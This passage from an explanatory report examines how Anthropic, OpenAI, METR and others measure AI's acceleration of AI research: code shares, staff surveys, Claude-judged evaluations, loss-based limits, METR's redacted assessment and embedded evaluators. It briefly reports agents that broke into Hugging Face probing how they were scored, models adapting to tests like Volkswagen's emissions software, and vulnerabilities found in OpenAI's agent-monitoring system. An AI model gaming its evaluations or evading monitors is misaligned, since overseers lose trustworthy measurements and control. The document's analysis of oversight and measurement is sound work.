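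For tasks with an exact checker, a fixed program is a safer evaluator than one that evolves, provided that people test it on invalid solutions and on valid solutions whose correct order is known. For open-ended work, a fixed grader may eventually accept everything, so an evolving grader looks like the better option if people keep adding labelled examples of the system's latest work to the anchor.

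No experiment has tested that recommendation directly. Iacob and colleagues compared the agents that fixed and evolving evaluators produced, but did not measure how many faults people caught under each arrangement. A fair test would give both arrangements the same amount of human time, then have experts who took no part in the search judge the final work. These experts could be like the outside assessors that some AI companies now let in.

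## How AI developers and outside evaluators track AI-run AI research

AI companies develop each new model using people, hardware and, increasingly, their current models. To measure what the models contribute, researchers would ideally give an early model and a late one the same starting point and budget, as in the HyperAgents transfer test. Nobody can rerun a year of a company's research that way, so outsiders rely on indirect measures. The companies choose most of these measures and calculate them from data that only they hold.

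### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Including scripts and experimental code, the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software, not people. Neither figure shows how hard the code was to write or who decided what to build.

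Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for the evaluator METR, tried to estimate what the figure implies for research output. If each line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold in every economic model Kwa considered. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because if Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in finished work. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

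Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up a whole project by less, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding takes up a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. An eightfold gain in coding speed makes a project about 2.1 times faster if coding is 60% of the work, and about 1.4 times faster if it is 30%. Anthropic has already run into this limit because people can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it.

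Surveys are meant to cover the whole job, but people find their questions hard to answer. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by October, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, finding that the answers gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

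### Claude as the judge of Claude

Some of Anthropic's other figures depend on Claude evaluating Claude. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, but a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. If the judge slightly overrates all Claude models by a similar amount, both percentages are too high but the trend is roughly right. If it overrates newer models more, the trend is wrong too. Staff behaviour gives the figures some support, since Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year.

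Another test measures research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

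The sample favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time, so it evidently doesn't side with Claude regardless. If this rate and the 64% both held in general, a model would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose poorly in more than 68% of them.

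One project studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computation cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents' methods were partly specific to that setup.

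### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone.

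Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the essay's examples, which compare loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

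| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

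Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train their models or format the test. A limit on loss would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route. These are examples of Goodhart's law. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and wants to share data with OpenAI and others.

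### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure that last quantity during a visit to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and reported on it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

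METR's main calculation compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

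| Analysis | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because an index point has no natural size. Anyone who says that progress doubled has to assume that a rise from 150 to 160 is as large as a rise from 130 to 140.

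METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier published estimate was about 1.7, and that with public models alone someone could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make this reading less plausible, and only Anthropic could supply them.

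The comparison also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI, which created the index that Anthropic adapted, found that the best score from any developer began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, just after METR's baseline starts. Anthropic's recent pace would therefore probably look even faster against earlier years. But Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

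### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is a subjective judgement. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the company would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher said they try far more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to implement, while another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

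METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which labour $L$, human or AI, and research compute $C$ combine as

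$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles too, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. After accounting for research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to count the extra compute as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought it only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the 80% could still be a fair answer to what would have happened without AI. If the company would have bought it anyway, Tadepalli's lower figure is closer. Which case applies depends on how Anthropic allocates its compute, which outsiders can't see in enough detail.

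### What Anthropic withheld

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose any refusal or removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it found most informative. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

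Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason if faster progress is itself dangerous, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. Readers also can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

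Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could miss how close the company's estimate of AI's effect on its research speed was to a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. It had become less confident that the speed-up was below two because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR also saw the private version. Brinsa writes that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the acceleration had been 1.2.

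Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains when it is met. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold.

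The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can tell whether the true figure is above two. A company that waits for clear proof will probably act late, so it would be safer to respond once the range includes the threshold. Anthropic currently defines the threshold, holds the data that would show whether it has been crossed, and decides which of that data to make public.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for AI companies to publish: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It also set out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents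 and monitor figures such as these three.

Experience at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests why it would help for outside evaluators to have a continuing presence at AI companies. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. Evaluators who stay can test repairs and see whether a company stops reporting a number once it becomes unfavourable. They would still need the company's consent for what they publish unless their agreement says otherwise.

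### Salvaggio's objections

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that METR's figures show a system on its way to improving itself. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers software can check, and developers now train models on that kind of task. Salvaggio accepts that better scores on these tasks are real gains, but they don't imply progress in choosing research questions or recognising a dead end.

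METR concedes most of this, limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks and calling the link to broader ability uncertain. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that this could change.

Salvaggio also cites a study in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not take feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. This is better evidence about research judgement than any benchmark with an answer key, but the study tested agents working alone, whereas METR measured a company where people still direct the research. Anthropic argues that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed up research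 a good deal without having good judgement. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. That comparison applies once people are no longer involved, and METR does not claim that this has happened.

Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic and notes that it came out shortly before the company's stock market listing. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

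### Speed and control

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast research moves and why. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson instead asks what separates ordinary AI development from real recursive self-improvement, and which configurations require stricter safeguards from developers.

A company's pace of AI research may not show how much of the process its agents control. A company might double its pace while people approve every change to the training code and the tests. It would exceed a speed threshold, although people could still inspect the process. Another company might let agents rewrite both a training procedure and the grader that judges it, on a small model, with no measurable effect on its overall pace. This arrangement would stay below a speed threshold, even though errors in the grader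 could carry over from one version to the next. A rule based on configuration would depend on what the agents can edit, whether they can change their own grader, and who approves the result. Evaluators could check much of this from permissions and logs, without estimating whether progress is 1.8 or 2.2 times faster.

### Why better benchmarks are not enough

When a benchmark saturates or leaks into training data, the usual response is to build a harder one. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that harder benchmarks can't make measurement stable, because the developers being measured also learn from the measurements. They compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. They add that an AI model can adapt to test conditions by itself, without anyone planning the cheating.

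They overstate how directly models adapt to an evaluation. They write that models absorb its lessons while it is still running, but a model's weights normally don't change during a test. The adaptation usually comes later, when developers train the next version, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face did try during an evaluation to learn how they were being scored. Measures also don't all decay in the same way. A proof checker, for example, stays sound but stops distinguishing between systems once they all pass.

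The practical proposals from Gasser and colleagues are sound even without the stronger claim. They want several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score, because a model can improve on one dimension while getting worse on another. They want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it was designed to measure. They also want oversight bodies to look for signs of decay, such as sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, or benchmark gains that don't show up in real outcomes.

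Anthropic and METR have both reported saturation, so by this standard the benchmarks behind the estimate of 1.9 are already due for review. A useful review would check whether a rise in the AECI still predicts that models will do better on research projects graded by people.

Gasser and colleagues also ask for several evaluators with different incentives, to make it harder for a company to capture them. One reason to take this concern seriously is that METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not face that risk.
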